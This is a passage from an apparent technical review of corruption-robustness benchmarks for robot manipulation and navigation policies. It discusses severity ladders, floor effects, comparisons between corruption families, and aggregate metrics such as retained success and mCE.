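Success rates can also rise with severity when the levels have a clear physical order. With the scene camera moved to a new position, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 70.6% of LIBERO-Object episodes at level 3, 83.2% at level 4 and 91.2% at level 5. Its success rate also rose on LIBERO-Spatial, from 71.0% to 83.6%, but fell on the other two task suites. A test at level 5 alone would have missed the policy's lowest success rate on LIBERO-Object.

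Most benchmarks apply one fault at a time, but faults can also occur together. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested some pairs. Speckle noise alone left point-goal success at 67.42%, and adding random motion errors lowered it to 62.69%. Most pairs did slightly more damage than the visual corruption alone, but a few did slightly less.

The effect of a second source of error was much larger for Occupancy Anticipation, a map-building system that won the point-goal contest in the 2020 Habitat Challenge. With colour and depth cameras and no other noise, it succeeded in 92.5% of clean episodes and 94.8% of episodes with level 5 spatter. Under the contest's own noisy conditions, a different trained version succeeded in 65.9% of episodes, falling to 41.6% when spatter replaced the usual noise in the colour image. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but the results suggest that a corruption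 that is harmless alone can greatly reduce success when combined with other sources of error.

Lee and colleagues start each corruption at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through a reference episode. Their results are averages over start times, so a deliberate search for the most harmful start time might find lower success.

Averaging over tasks hides further variation. With the wrist camera's mounting perturbed at severity level 5, π0.5 succeeded in 19.1% of episodes across the four LIBERO suites, but in 8.4% on LIBERO-Long. The lowest success rate found in testing therefore depends on how finely the benchmark divides its results.

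Sampling error, by contrast, makes the tested minimum too low. LIBERO-MOR has 66 corrupted settings with 200 episodes each. If a policy's true success rate were 60% in every setting, the lowest of 66 independent measurements would on average be roughly 52%, about 2.4 standard errors too low. Rerunning the worst setting with new random seeds would remove this bias.

### Which levels researchers report

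Chattopadhyay and colleagues report their main results only at level 5 and put the level 3 results in an appendix, citing lack of space.

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use levels 3 to 5 of the ImageNet-C corruptions, a range they say they chose to stress-test their policy's design. Their policy, also called StableVLA, modifies an existing one, VLA-Adapter, by adding a new connection between the image encoder and the language model, designed to filter out noise. They did not train either policy on the test corruptions. The level 5 scores are averages over 18 or 19 corruption types, so they don't show the success rate for any single family of corruptions or the lowest rate measured. VLA-Adapter averages 58.5% on LIBERO-Spatial at level 5, but Fu and colleagues found that severe blur could reduce its success to zero.

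Lee and colleagues also use level 5 by default, but on the LIBERO-Plus scale, which goes up to at least level 7. Zoom blur, for example, averages copies of the image at magnifications up to 1.2 times at level 3, 1.3 times at level 5 and 1.4 times at level 7. Their main results are therefore for a setting below the most severe, although a reader used to ImageNet-C's five levels could easily assume that level 5 is the maximum.

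### Separating strong policies

One reason to use severe settings is that mild ones may not separate good policies. The results of Fu and colleagues on LIBERO-Spatial illustrate this:

| Policy | Clean | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVLA | 96.2% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 82.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.6% | 89.3% | 84.0% | 72.1% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 88.3% | 79.0% | 62.4% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.0% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 58.5% |
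| OpenVLA | 80.0% | 40.9% | 24.6% | 14.7% |

StableVLA and VLA-Adapter are 0.7 points apart at level 3 and 23.5 points apart at level 5. Judged only at level 3, the new design would seem to make little difference.

When a corruption barely lowers a policy's success rate, there is little room to improve it. Lee and colleagues tested SALT, a method that adjusts a policy while the policy is running. Fog lowered GR00T-N1.7's success rate by only 3.5 points, to 78.0%, and SALT raised it to 78.5%. Glass blur lowered the success rate to 40.0%, and SALT raised it to 54.0%.

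If a setting is too severe, however, all the policies fail and their scores bunch together again. This is a floor effect. Defocus blur in LIBERO-MOR, tested by Chen and colleagues, is a clear case:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.0% | 37.0% | 1.5% |
| π0.5 | 72.5% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| UniVLA | 52.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

These three policies are within 1.5 points of one another at level 3, but OpenVLA-OFT is 35 points ahead of UniVLA at level 2. Reporting only level 3 would make them look equally fragile.

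A simple model shows where comparisons are most informative. Suppose two policies are similar, and the odds of success of the better one are always higher by the same small factor, e^δ. If both succeed at a rate near p, the gap between their success rates is about δp(1 − p). With n independent episodes per policy, the standard error of the measured gap is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

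δ√(np(1 − p)/2),

which is largest at p = 50%. At p = 5%, the same ratio requires 0.25/0.0475 ≈ 5.3 times as many episodes. By symmetry, so does p = 95%. A setting that nearly every policy fails is as uninformative as a clean test that nearly every policy passes. Real policies don't follow this model exactly, but it suggests choosing a setting of intermediate difficulty rather than the hardest one available. In the LIBERO-Long results of Fu and colleagues, for example, StableVLA's lead over VLA-Adapter is 12.8 points at level 3, 21.4 at level 4 and 19.1 at level 5.

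Floor effects also distort measures of how much performance a policy loses. Fu and colleagues tested policies on a real robot, with ten attempts per task at each setting. They used levels 2 to 4 for Gaussian noise because stronger noise had made all the baseline policies collapse in preliminary tests. Even at these levels, VLA-Adapter's success rate at pouring water fell from 40% in clean attempts to zero, while π0.5's fell from 70% to 10%. VLA-Adapter lost 40 points and π0.5 lost 60, but this doesn't show that VLA-Adapter is more robust, because it started at 40% and could not have lost more.

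Relative improvements have a similar problem. On LIBERO-Object, StableVLA's lead over VLA-Adapter is almost the same at level 4 (39.5 points) and level 5 (40.9 points). As a percentage of VLA-Adapter's score, though, the lead grows from 90% to 140%, mainly because VLA-Adapter's score falls from 44.1% to 29.3%.

Partial credit can reveal differences that don't appear in a success rate. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that with defocus blur and motion drift together, the camera-only policy succeeded in 4.57% of object-goal episodes. When the simulator ended the episode as soon as the object was in range and in view, success rose by 13.88 points, so the robot was often reaching the object but failing to stop. Lee and colleagues give partial credit for completed steps in their real-robot tests, but no method made meaningful progress at stacking blocks with the lights off.

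### Saving computation

Testing only the top level, level 3, would reduce LIBERO-MOR from 13,200 corrupted episodes per policy to 4,400. Computing time already limits what researchers test. Fu and colleagues left glass blur out of three of the four LIBERO suites because computing it during each episode took too long.

Testing only at the most severe setting saves effort, but it doesn't show when a policy starts to fail. In the LIBERO-Spatial results above, VLA-Adapter ranks second of five at level 3 and fourth at level 5. Both rankings are correct for their settings, but testing at a single level would not reveal that the order changes.

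The most severe setting may also never occur in practice. If the scene camera were rotated by 25°, an operator would probably notice and remount it. A small knock seems more likely to rotate it by 5°. At 25°, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 17.8% of LIBERO-Long episodes and X-VLA in 1.8%, so neither is usable at that angle. At 5°, they succeeded in 90.2% and 49.2%, which is a more useful comparison for someone choosing between the two.

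### A safety margin

Testing at the most severe setting is useful because a policy that copes with it should also cope with milder ones. With its command frame rotated by 25° (level 5), X-VLA succeeded in 96.4% of LIBERO-Long episodes, compared with 96.6% of clean ones. Its success rate at the next three milder levels was between 95.8% and 96.2%, so for this fault those tests added little to the level 5 result.

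High success at the most severe level suggests high success at milder levels, assuming that a higher level is at least as hard as a lower one. That assumption was false for Cosmos Policy when the camera was moved. Failure at the most severe level is weak evidence about performance at milder levels. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, succeeded 1.5% of the time under the strongest defocus blur but 68.0% of the time under the mildest.

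A safety margin also needs a known baseline, such as the working load of a cable that an engineer tests at twice that load. Cui and colleagues describe the mild end of their ladders as everyday drift, but they chose the magnitudes themselves rather than taking them from measurements of real robots. Chen and colleagues cite no such measurements for LIBERO-MOR either. Without measurements of how far cameras usually move or how late commands usually arrive, no one can say how much margin a pass at the top level provides.

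### Whether the task is still possible

A low score at a severe setting may mean the task has become impossible. A dynamics corruption can make the task physically impossible, so even a controller with perfect knowledge would fail. A sensor corruption doesn't change the physics, but it can remove information that every policy would need. With a black camera image, for example, the arm could still physically reach a bowl, but a policy that relied on the camera to find the bowl would have to guess where it is.

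Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested what a robot could achieve under four visual corruptions by training its policy further in the corrupted test scenes, with full feedback on the point-goal task, for about 166,000 steps. Before this training, the policy's success rate without corruption was 98.82%.

| Corruption | Before | After | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 75.89% | 97.18% | 93% |
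| Spatter | 33.58% | 91.81% | 89% |
| Cracked lens | 82.07% | 96.54% | 86% |
| Narrow field of view | 42.49% | 72.88% | 54% |

Spatter does the most damage of the seven visual corruptions in this task, but the trained policy still succeeds in more than nine episodes out of ten. The image and the position sensor must therefore still provide enough information to complete the task, and most of the original drop in success occurred because the policy couldn't use it. Part of the recovery may have come from learning the layout of the test apartments. Training the policy further in clean versions of those apartments and then testing it with spatter would show how much.

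The results for the narrow field of view are harder to interpret. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call these results an "anecdotal upper bound" on what a robot could gain from the same amount of practice. They are also a lower bound on how many episodes are possible, since one policy succeeded in 72.88% of them and a better or longer-trained policy might do more. Another policy, trained with randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images but never on the corrupted scenes, reached 71.70%. The similar scores could mean that both policies are near the limit for such a narrow view, or that neither had the right training. A policy with an additional, uncorrupted depth camera reached 89.08%, so most of the episodes are physically possible, but colour images alone may not be enough.

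For three faults that can make the task physically harder (control rate, robot base and table height), Cui and colleagues built a controller that is given the fault and tries to follow a human demonstration. They split the base and table faults by direction, which gave 80 cases. A case passed if the controller's success rate was at least 80% of its rate without any fault. Fifty cases passed and 30 failed.

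The team first excluded the cases that failed, but an audit showed that nearly all of them were solvable. In 29 of the 30 cases, at least one tested policy kept 30% or more of its clean success rate, and in 17 a policy succeeded more than 85% of the time. The remaining case was the largest displacement of the robot's base on LIBERO-Goal, where four policies still had a combined 20 successes.

The reference controller itself was the problem. Twenty-five of the 30 failures were on LIBERO-Goal, where it succeeded only 58% to 68% of the time at every severity level, while the tested policies succeeded in 91% to 100% of episodes at level 1. A reference controller can show that a task is possible but not that it is impossible, because a different controller might succeed where it fails.

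The exclusions had also raised the average scores of four policies by 0.7 to 1.6 points, with the largest gains for the less robust policies. They removed some of the most informative tests, including the 5 Hz control rate on LIBERO-Spatial, where π0.5 succeeded in about 32% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 2%. Cui and colleagues therefore restored all the cases and kept the controller's results only as supporting information.

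Their final rule requires that a controller or a tested policy has solved every condition. Meeting it shows that success is possible under each condition, but not in every episode. If a policy keeps 30% of its clean success rate, some of the episodes it fails could be impossible. The team also counts camera faults and pose noise as solvable because they leave the physics unchanged, but the degraded observations may still lack the information needed for the task. A separate check on which objects the altered cameras can see partly addresses this.

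### When the average and the minimum disagree

The average and the tested minimum can favour different policies. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 succeeds in 62.68% of all corrupted episodes and GR00T-N1.7 in 57.38%. At level 3, π0.5 has the higher success rate under 17 of the 22 corruptions. These are the results at that level that decide the comparison:

| Level 3 | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 corruptions | 53.8% | 51.0% |
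| Defocus blur | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Motion blur | 0.5% | 53.0% |
| Hand-pose noise | 31.0% | 16.5% |
| Occlusion | 21.5% | 20.5% |
| Lowest of 22 corruptions | 0.0% | 16.5% |

π0.5 leads on average, but its lowest score is 0%, compared with 16.5% for GR00T-N1.7. Chance cannot explain this difference. With no successes in 200 episodes, π0.5's true success rate is very unlikely to exceed 2%, while the standard error of GR00T-N1.7's score is about 2.6 points. Nor is the task impossible under that much blur, since TBD-VLA succeeds in 55.5% of the same episodes.

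The result depends on where Chen and colleagues ended their ladders. If the two blur ladders had stopped at level 2, π0.5's lowest score would have been 21.5%, under occlusion, and it would have beaten GR00T-N1.7 on both measures. Adding a level to another ladder could change the order again. The tested minimum is especially sensitive to these choices because a single setting determines it, whereas each of the 66 settings counts for only 1.5% of the average.

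Which policy is better depends on which faults are likely. If the camera may lose focus during work, GR00T-N1.7 is safer despite its lower average. If the focus is fixed and the arm moves slowly enough to avoid motion blur, π0.5's score of zero is irrelevant and its lead under most other corruptions matters more. An operator who knows how often each fault occurs could use an average weighted by those frequencies instead of either figure.

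## Comparing one corruption family with another

A results table with one row per corruption invites comparison between the rows. If a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes under level 3 noise but only 45% under level 3 blur, readers tend to conclude that it is less robust to blur. The reasoning runs:

- Success falls further under blur than under noise at the same level.
- The two levels are equally severe.
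- Therefore, the policy is less robust to blur than to noise.

A benchmark measures how far success falls under each corruption family, but designers set each family's severity levels separately, so there is usually no basis for assuming that the same level is equally severe across families. If success falls further under blur than under another corruption, the blur levels may be harsher. Similarly, a student who scores 45% in chemistry and 90% in history is not necessarily worse at chemistry, because the chemistry exam may have been harder.

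Researchers can make two kinds of claim without matching severity across corruption families. They can compare policies under the same disturbance, such as a camera rotated by 10°. They can also describe a policy's response to each corruption in that corruption's own units.

### Occlusion and motion blur in LIBERO-MOR

The results of π0.5 in LIBERO-MOR show how much a comparison can depend on the ladders. Chen and colleagues covered part of the image in one test and applied motion blur in another:

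| Level | Share of image covered | Success | Blur filter | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 62.0% | 5 px | 65.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 45.0% | 9 px | 34.5% |
| 3 | 40% | 21.5% | 15 px | 0.5% |
| Mean | | 42.8% | | 33.3% |

Occlusion does more harm at level 1, and motion blur does more at levels 2 and 3. On average, blur looks worse by 9.5 points. If the blur ladder had stopped at 9 pixels, the same policy would have had a mean of 49.8% under blur, and occlusion would have looked worse by about 7 points.

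Removing the top level from both severity scales would leave blur slightly worse, at 49.8% compared with 53.5%. But pairing a 15-pixel filter with 40% coverage is arbitrary. Another team could reasonably stop the blur at 9 pixels and still cover 40% of the image.

The 3-point gap at level 1 is within sampling error for 200 episodes per setting. The order of defocus blur and occlusion reverses more clearly as severity increases. π0.5 succeeds in 72.5% of episodes under the mildest defocus blur, 10.5 points more than under the mildest occlusion, but in none under the strongest defocus blur.

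Some comparisons hold for every combination of tested levels. π0.5 succeeds at least 72.5% of the time with noise on the joint angles and at most 62.0% of the time with occlusion, so occlusion looks worse. The 22 corruptions form 231 pairs, and π0.5's success ranges don't overlap in 92 of them. In the other 139, some choice of levels would produce a tie or reverse the order. Even when the ranges don't overlap, the ranking applies only to the settings tested. Covering 1% of the image might be harmless, and joint errors much larger than the tested maximum of 0.05 radians might be disastrous.

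Results for two other policies show that no severity scale could rank motion blur and occlusion in the same order for every policy. TBD-VLA succeeds in at least 64.5% of episodes at every level of blur but in at most 52.0% with occlusion. UniVLA succeeds in at most 4.0% under blur and at least 8.0% with occlusion. Occlusion is therefore worse than blur for TBD-VLA however their levels are matched, and the reverse is true for UniVLA. The gap between UniVLA's 4.0% and 8.0% could be chance, but the gap at level 1 is much larger, with 4.0% under blur and 28.0% with occlusion.

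Chen and colleagues rank all 22 corruptions by the average share of clean success that the seven policies retain. Occlusion is the most harmful, at 32.7%, and extra objects the least, at 78.0%. The ranking is correct for the settings tested, but it does not show that robots in general cope better with clutter than with a partly covered lens. Chen and colleagues describe the severity scales as family-specific. They also report that dropped commands do less damage than delayed ones for every policy "under the tested settings". The qualification matters because the test drops between 5% and 20% of commands but delays every command by one to five steps.

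### RobustNav's ranking

The same problem was already present in navigation in 2021. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that "not all corruptions are equally bad" and single out spatter and motor failure as the extreme cases for the point-goal robot with only a colour camera. These are some of their success rates:

| Corruption | Setting | Point-goal, colour only | Point-goal, colour and depth | Object-goal, colour only |
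|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.82% | 98.54% | 31.05% |
| Motion blur | Level 5 | 95.72% | 99.36% | 10.59% |
| Motion drift | 10° per forward move | 95.72% | 93.36% | 29.68% |
| Spatter | Level 5 | 33.58% | 98.91% | 6.76% |
| Motor failure | One turn direction lost | 20.56% | 20.56% | 4.20% |

Motor failure has the lowest success rate in the colour-only point-goal column, but it completely removes one of the robot's four actions. A motor that failed on one turn in ten would presumably do much less harm, as would spatter below level 5. The table therefore supports conclusions about these settings but not about motor faults and dirty lenses in general.

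Equal success does not establish equal severity either. Level 5 motion blur and 10° of drift produce exactly the same success rate in the colour-only point-goal test, but in object-goal navigation the robot retains 34% of its clean success under blur and 96% under drift. Blur probably does more harm there because the robot has to recognise the object.

Adding a depth camera also changes which corruption is more harmful. With colour alone, spatter is far more harmful than drift. With an uncorrupted depth camera as well, the same spatter on the colour image does no measurable harm, while drift still lowers success by about 5 points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that robots with depth rely much less on colour. Success under motor failure, which leaves the robot unable to turn left, is identical with and without depth.

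### Classifying images and navigating

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran all seven visual corruptions, not only speckle noise and spatter, on their image classifier. This allows a comparison that does not need a common severity scale. Each corruption keeps nearly the same setting in both tests, so the question is only whether the order of difficulty stays the same:

| Corruption | Classifier accuracy | Point-goal success, colour only |
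|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76% | 98.82% |
| Cracked lens | 57.71% | 82.07% |
| Narrow field of view | 45.44% | 42.49% |
| Low light | 35.76% | 94.36% |
| Spatter | 19.73% | 33.58% |
| Motion blur | 10.11% | 95.72% |
| Defocus blur | 9.39% | 75.89% |
| Speckle noise | 7.79% | 67.42% |

The order of the corruptions from worst to mildest changes almost completely between the classifier and the robot. Motion blur is among the three worst for the classifier but the mildest for the robot. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.04, where 1 means identical orders, −1 means opposite orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. The two orders would agree if each corruption setting had a single severity that determined its effect on any system.

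The corruptions are not quite identical, because the team could not change the lens behind existing photographs and instead imitated a narrow field of view by cropping them. Without that corruption, the rank correlation rises to 0.31, which is still low. Seven corruptions are too few for a precise estimate, but the individual reversals are large.

The classifier learned from photographs and the robot moved through simulated apartments, but the type of image can explain at most part of the difference between their results. The team also trained an object detector, Mask R-CNN, on images from the simulator. Its detection score fell from 62.93 to 7.96 with spatter and to 6.56 in low light, so the two corruptions were about equally harmful to it. The point-goal robot, however, succeeded in 33.58% of episodes with spatter and 94.36% in low light.

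A more likely reason is that the tasks need different information. A point-goal robot has a position sensor and mainly has to find a clear path. A dark image may still show where the walls are, even if objects are hard to identify. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that methods that make image recognition robust may need changes to work for navigation.

### Eleven hardware faults at level 3

LIBERO-RIG produces a wide spread between faults at the same level. Cui and colleagues report these level 3 success rates for the eight policies tested on all four task suites, with a combined clean rate of 93.2%:

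| Fault | Level 3 setting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera's position | 20° arc, 1.2× change in distance | 44.8% |
| Scene camera's orientation | 10° | 59.6% |
| Robot base moved | 5 cm, 10° | 69.2% |
| Rotated command frame | 10° | 75.2% |
| Scene camera's field of view | ±8° | 77.7% |
| Control rate | 50 Hz | 78.6% |
| Table height | ±4 cm | 84.6% |
| Gripper pad size | ±15% | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera's mounting | 4°, 10 mm | 89.0% |
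| Command strength | ±20% | 90.8% |
| Noise on the reported hand pose | 10 mm, 2° | 93.1% |

Cui and colleagues shuffled the fault labels 10,000 times within each combination of policy and task suite, and no shuffle produced differences as large as the real ones. This is strong evidence that the eleven settings differ in their effects. The test cannot show that moving a camera by 20° and adding 10 mm of noise are equally large faults, and neither could running more episodes.

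In Cui and colleagues' benchmark, the fault with the lowest success rate is different at each of levels 3, 4 and 5. At level 3 it is moving the camera, which fits their conclusion that camera placement is the most damaging fault. At level 4 it is a control rate of 5 Hz, with 15.3% success. At level 5 it is the rotated command frame, with 27.9%, and three other faults are between 30% and 34%.

Another pair of corruptions in the table changes order even more sharply between severity levels. At level 3, a misaligned wrist camera does less harm than altered gripper pads. At level 5, the camera fault does more harm, with a combined success rate of 43.5%, compared with 73.5% for the pads. A reader who saw only one of these levels would be misled about the other.

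Sharing a physical unit does not make two corruption families comparable. The camera orientation and command frame ladders use the same five angles, but at 10° the camera fault does more damage (59.6% against 75.2% for the frame fault), while at 25° the frame fault does slightly more (27.9% against 30.7% for the camera fault). The same angle also produces a different kind of error in each family. A 10° camera rotation, split over three axes, tilts the camera by about 5.8° and shifts the image up or down by about 12% of its height. A 10° frame rotation sends the hand about 3.5 cm to one side over a 20 cm movement if the policy does not correct it.

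Which fault is worse also depends on the policy. Rotating the camera by 10° and running the controller at 50 Hz differ by 19 points on average, but the team's paired test does not reliably distinguish the two faults. Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, succeeds in 87.5% of episodes with the rotated camera and 56.0% at 50 Hz, while π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeds in 78.0% and 91.6%, respectively. Incorrect command strength and pose noise are only 2.3 points apart, but the test does distinguish them because the difference is much more consistent across policies.

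Cui and colleagues acknowledge these limits in their appendices. They describe the levels as ordered but "not on a common scale across axes", so their test of whether damage rises with severity uses only ranks within each fault. They also warn against using their table of tolerances to compare faults. However, the main text presents the ranking as its first finding without these warnings.

### Large samples and unequal categories

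A larger sample can make the measured order of the categories very precise without making the categories comparable. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, tested ABot-M0, a VLA, on 10,030 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus. The policy had trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, on which it succeeded 96.75% of the time. Its success rate on the altered tasks was 80.03%, with large differences between categories:

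| Category | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1,142 | 94.92% |
| Background textures | 1,076 | 94.05% |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 90.19% |
| Language | 1,537 | 83.86% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 79.08% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 65.67% |
| Robot's starting position | 1,550 | 60.77% |

With more than 1,000 tasks in each category, the standard errors are at most about 1.2 points, so sampling error is unlikely to change most of the order. Ma and colleagues caution that the categories differ in difficulty and composition and that the comparison does not establish a cause. The light changes may simply be milder than the camera changes.

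The mix of tasks in a category matters because the original tasks are not equally hard under alteration. Across the four LIBERO suites, ABot-M0's success rate ranges from 75.38% on LIBERO-Goal to 86.26% on LIBERO-Spatial. A category with a larger share of LIBERO-Goal tasks would look harder even if its alterations were no stronger. Ma and colleagues suggest that the low scores for camera viewpoint and starting position are a reason to improve geometric reasoning and the use of the arm's reported state. This hypothesis is worth testing, but gentler camera changes could have led to a different priority.

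### Comparing policies on each fault

Comparisons between policies avoid these difficulties when every policy faces the same settings. In LIBERO-RIG, π0.5 and X-VLA have nearly equal clean success rates, 96.9% and 97.6%. With the scene camera rotated by 10°, π0.5 succeeds in 93% of episodes and X-VLA in 20%. With the command frame rotated by 10°, X-VLA succeeds in 97% and π0.5 in 84%. π0.5 therefore copes better with the rotated camera and X-VLA with the rotated frame, which helps an operator choose between them but does not establish which rotation is more severe.

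The tolerances that Cui and colleagues report in physical units, with a pass mark of 80% success, allow a fuller description:

| Fault | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera's orientation | 15° | 5° | 2° |
| Scene camera's position (arc) | 10° | 10° | Less than 5° |
| Wrist camera's mounting | 4° | 4° | 4° |
| Rotated command frame | 10° | 5° | At least 25° |
| Robot base moved | 5 cm | 2 cm | 10 cm |
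| Table height | 7 cm | 4 cm | 2 cm |

Each row allows a fair comparison of the three policies. Each column profiles one policy, and an engineer can check that profile against a particular robot. If the robot's base may move up to 5 cm between shifts, OpenVLA-OFT is a poor choice for it and π0.5 is borderline. Finding π0.5's weakest point from its column would again require a way to compare centimetres with degrees.

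The tolerances depend on the pass mark as well as the spacing of the severity levels. Cui and colleagues also apply a stricter pass mark, which requires each policy to keep 90% of its clean success rate. Under that mark, π0.5's tolerance falls from 15° to 10° for camera rotation, from 10° to 5° for frame rotation, and from 5 cm to 2 cm for base movement.

### Training on visual corruptions

The effect of training is another question that researchers can study without a common scale. They can compare two versions of a policy on each fault and ask where the training helped. OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus, the version with extra training on LIBERO-Plus, make such a pair. Their success rates, averaged over the five levels of each fault, are:

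| Fault | In OFT-Plus's training | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera's orientation | Yes | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Scene camera's position | Yes | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Scene camera's field of view | Yes | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Wrist camera's mounting | No | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Robot base moved | No | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Rotated command frame | No | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Control rate | No | 66.1% | 65.3% |

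The sizes of the gains still depend on the severity ladders. For example, we cannot conclude that the training helped four times as much with position as with field of view, partly because OpenVLA-OFT had less room to improve on field of view. But we can tell a clear gain from no gain without matching the severity levels. The rotated frame lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 29 points from its clean rate, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but OFT-Plus does not improve on that lower rate.

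Cui and colleagues conclude that training on visual corruptions does not help with faults that do not show up in camera images. Their results suggest an even narrower benefit, that the training helped only with the kinds of camera change it included. A misaligned wrist camera and a displaced robot base both change the images, yet OFT-Plus does little or no better on them. A benchmark containing only scene camera faults would have made OFT-Plus look broadly robust.

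An earlier pilot study by the same team had similar results. The team replayed LIBERO demonstrations under randomly chosen camera setups and used them to train OpenVLA-OFT further. Performance under camera faults improved on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, the source of the replayed demonstrations, but performance under faults that don't show in camera images did not change. On LIBERO-Long, the clean success rate fell to 69%, apparently because the training mix contained too few long tasks. Increasing their share raised the rate to 85% but lost most of the gains under camera faults. Overall, the original policy retained an average of 0.79 of its clean success rate under faults, compared with 0.76 and about 0.71 for the two retrained versions.

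## Combining results into a single score

Benchmarks usually condense dozens of success rates into one score per policy so that readers can rank the policies. The formula and the weight given to each corruption can each change the ranking. The lowest success rate among the tested settings needs no weights, but it reflects only one setting, so benchmarks more often use some kind of average.

### Four formulas

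As before, S(f, k) is a policy's success rate under corruption family f at severity level k. Let S₀ be its clean success rate, F the number of families and K the number of levels in each. Three common scores are:

- Plain mean: M = (1/FK) Σ S(f, k), summed over all families and levels.
- Drop in points: D = S₀ − M.
- Retained success: R = M / S₀.

The fourth is the mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C. It uses error rates, E = 1 − S, and divides a model's total error in each family by that of a reference model:

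mCE = (1/F) Σ_f [ Σ_k E(f, k) / Σ_k E_ref(f, k) ].

A lower mCE is better, and the reference model scores 100% by definition. ImageNet-C uses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as its reference.

Suppose a benchmark has two families, with these success rates averaged over the levels:

| | Clean | Blur | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Policy B | 70% | 42% | 63% |
| Reference policy | 80% | 20% | 60% |

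Policy A has a plain mean of (48 + 72)/2 = 60%. Its error rates are 52% and 28%, compared with 80% and 40% for the reference, so its mCE is (52/80 + 28/40)/2 = 67.5%. The four scores are:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 60% | 52.5% | A |
| Drop in points | 36 | 17.5 | B |
| Retained success | 62.5% | 75% | B |
| mCE | 67.5% | 82.5% | A |

Policy B loses less of its clean performance, but policy A completes more tasks in clean runs and under both corruptions, so an operator choosing between them would want A.

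### Dividing by clean success

Measuring the drop in points favors weak policies, because they have fewer points to lose. Retained success corrects this flaw. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the drop for ten policies. With the scene camera altered, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 1.1% and π0's fell from 94.2% to 15.8%. OpenVLA has the smaller drop, at 75.4 points compared with 78.4, even though it fails almost every time. Its retained success is 1.4%, compared with 16.8% for π0.

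Dividing a policy's corrupted score by its clean score is a fair adjustment only if a corruption spoils the same share of each policy's successes. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) found instead that most corruptions other than blur lowered the scores of the detectors they compared by a roughly fixed number of points, whatever the clean score. One detector scored 36.3 on clean images and 18.2 on corrupted ones. With a larger image encoder, it scored 41.3 and 23.4. The loss was about 18 points both times, but the ratio rose from 50.2% to 56.6%, so the larger model looks more robust by that measure. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by their mean score under corruption and ask for the clean score and the ratio to be reported alongside it.

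Errors in the clean measurement also affect retained success. UniVLA's clean success rate in LIBERO-MOR is 79%, with a standard error of 2.9 points, which by itself adds about 1.8 points of uncertainty to its retained success. If the clean and corrupted runs differ in some way besides the corruption, as the losses at LIBERO-MOR's mildest level suggest, the ratio includes that difference too.

Dividing by clean success does not make the corruption families comparable, because the same S₀ divides every family's result. A family with harsh settings still lowers the score just as much as before.

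### Dividing by a reference model

The mCE adjusts for differences between families, so the same reduction in error improves the score more in families that the reference policy handles well. In the example above, the reference policy makes twice as many errors under blur as under delay. Reducing a policy's error rate by one point improves its mCE by 0.625 points under blur and 1.25 points under delay.

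Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that always fails, in which case the mCE is the average error rate. Any baseline gives a usable score, but the choice of baseline can change how policies rank. Suppose policy C succeeds in 72% of episodes under blur and 48% under delay, the reverse of policy A. The two policies have the same mean success rate, but C's mCE is 82.5% and A's is 67.5%. Swapping the reference policy's results for blur and delay would swap these two scores.

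A reference that rarely fails also inflates other models' scores, because their failure rates are divided by its own. In LIBERO-RIG, OpenVLA-OFT fails in 32.7% of episodes when the command frame is rotated, and X-VLA fails in 3.2%. If X-VLA were the reference, OpenVLA-OFT would score about 1,000% on that fault, which would outweigh its results on most of the others.

The mCE also doesn't separate robustness from clean performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which replaces each error rate, for both the model and the reference, with its increase over the clean error rate. ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption increases its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that most of the apparent gain in robustness between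 the two classifiers came from better clean accuracy. In the example, policy A has a relative mCE of 100% and policy B 41%, so this measure also favours B.

### Weighting by corruption type or by domain

A plain mean still has weights, because it counts every item in the list equally and the designers decide what goes on the list. Chen and colleagues give each of LIBERO-MOR's 22 corruption types the same weight. Ten types affect vision and two affect the environment, so vision makes up 45% of the score and the environment 9%. An equally simple rule would give each of the five domains 20%:

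| Policy | Drop in points | Retained success, types equal | Retained success, domains equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 34.32 | 64.62% | 68.39% |
| TBD-VLA | 36.00 | 62.30% | 63.17% |
| CogACT | 35.67 | 62.06% | 63.88% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 37.62 | 60.40% | 61.76% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 43.86 | 52.58% | 54.31% |
| AVA-VLA | 45.33 | 52.29% | 53.05% |
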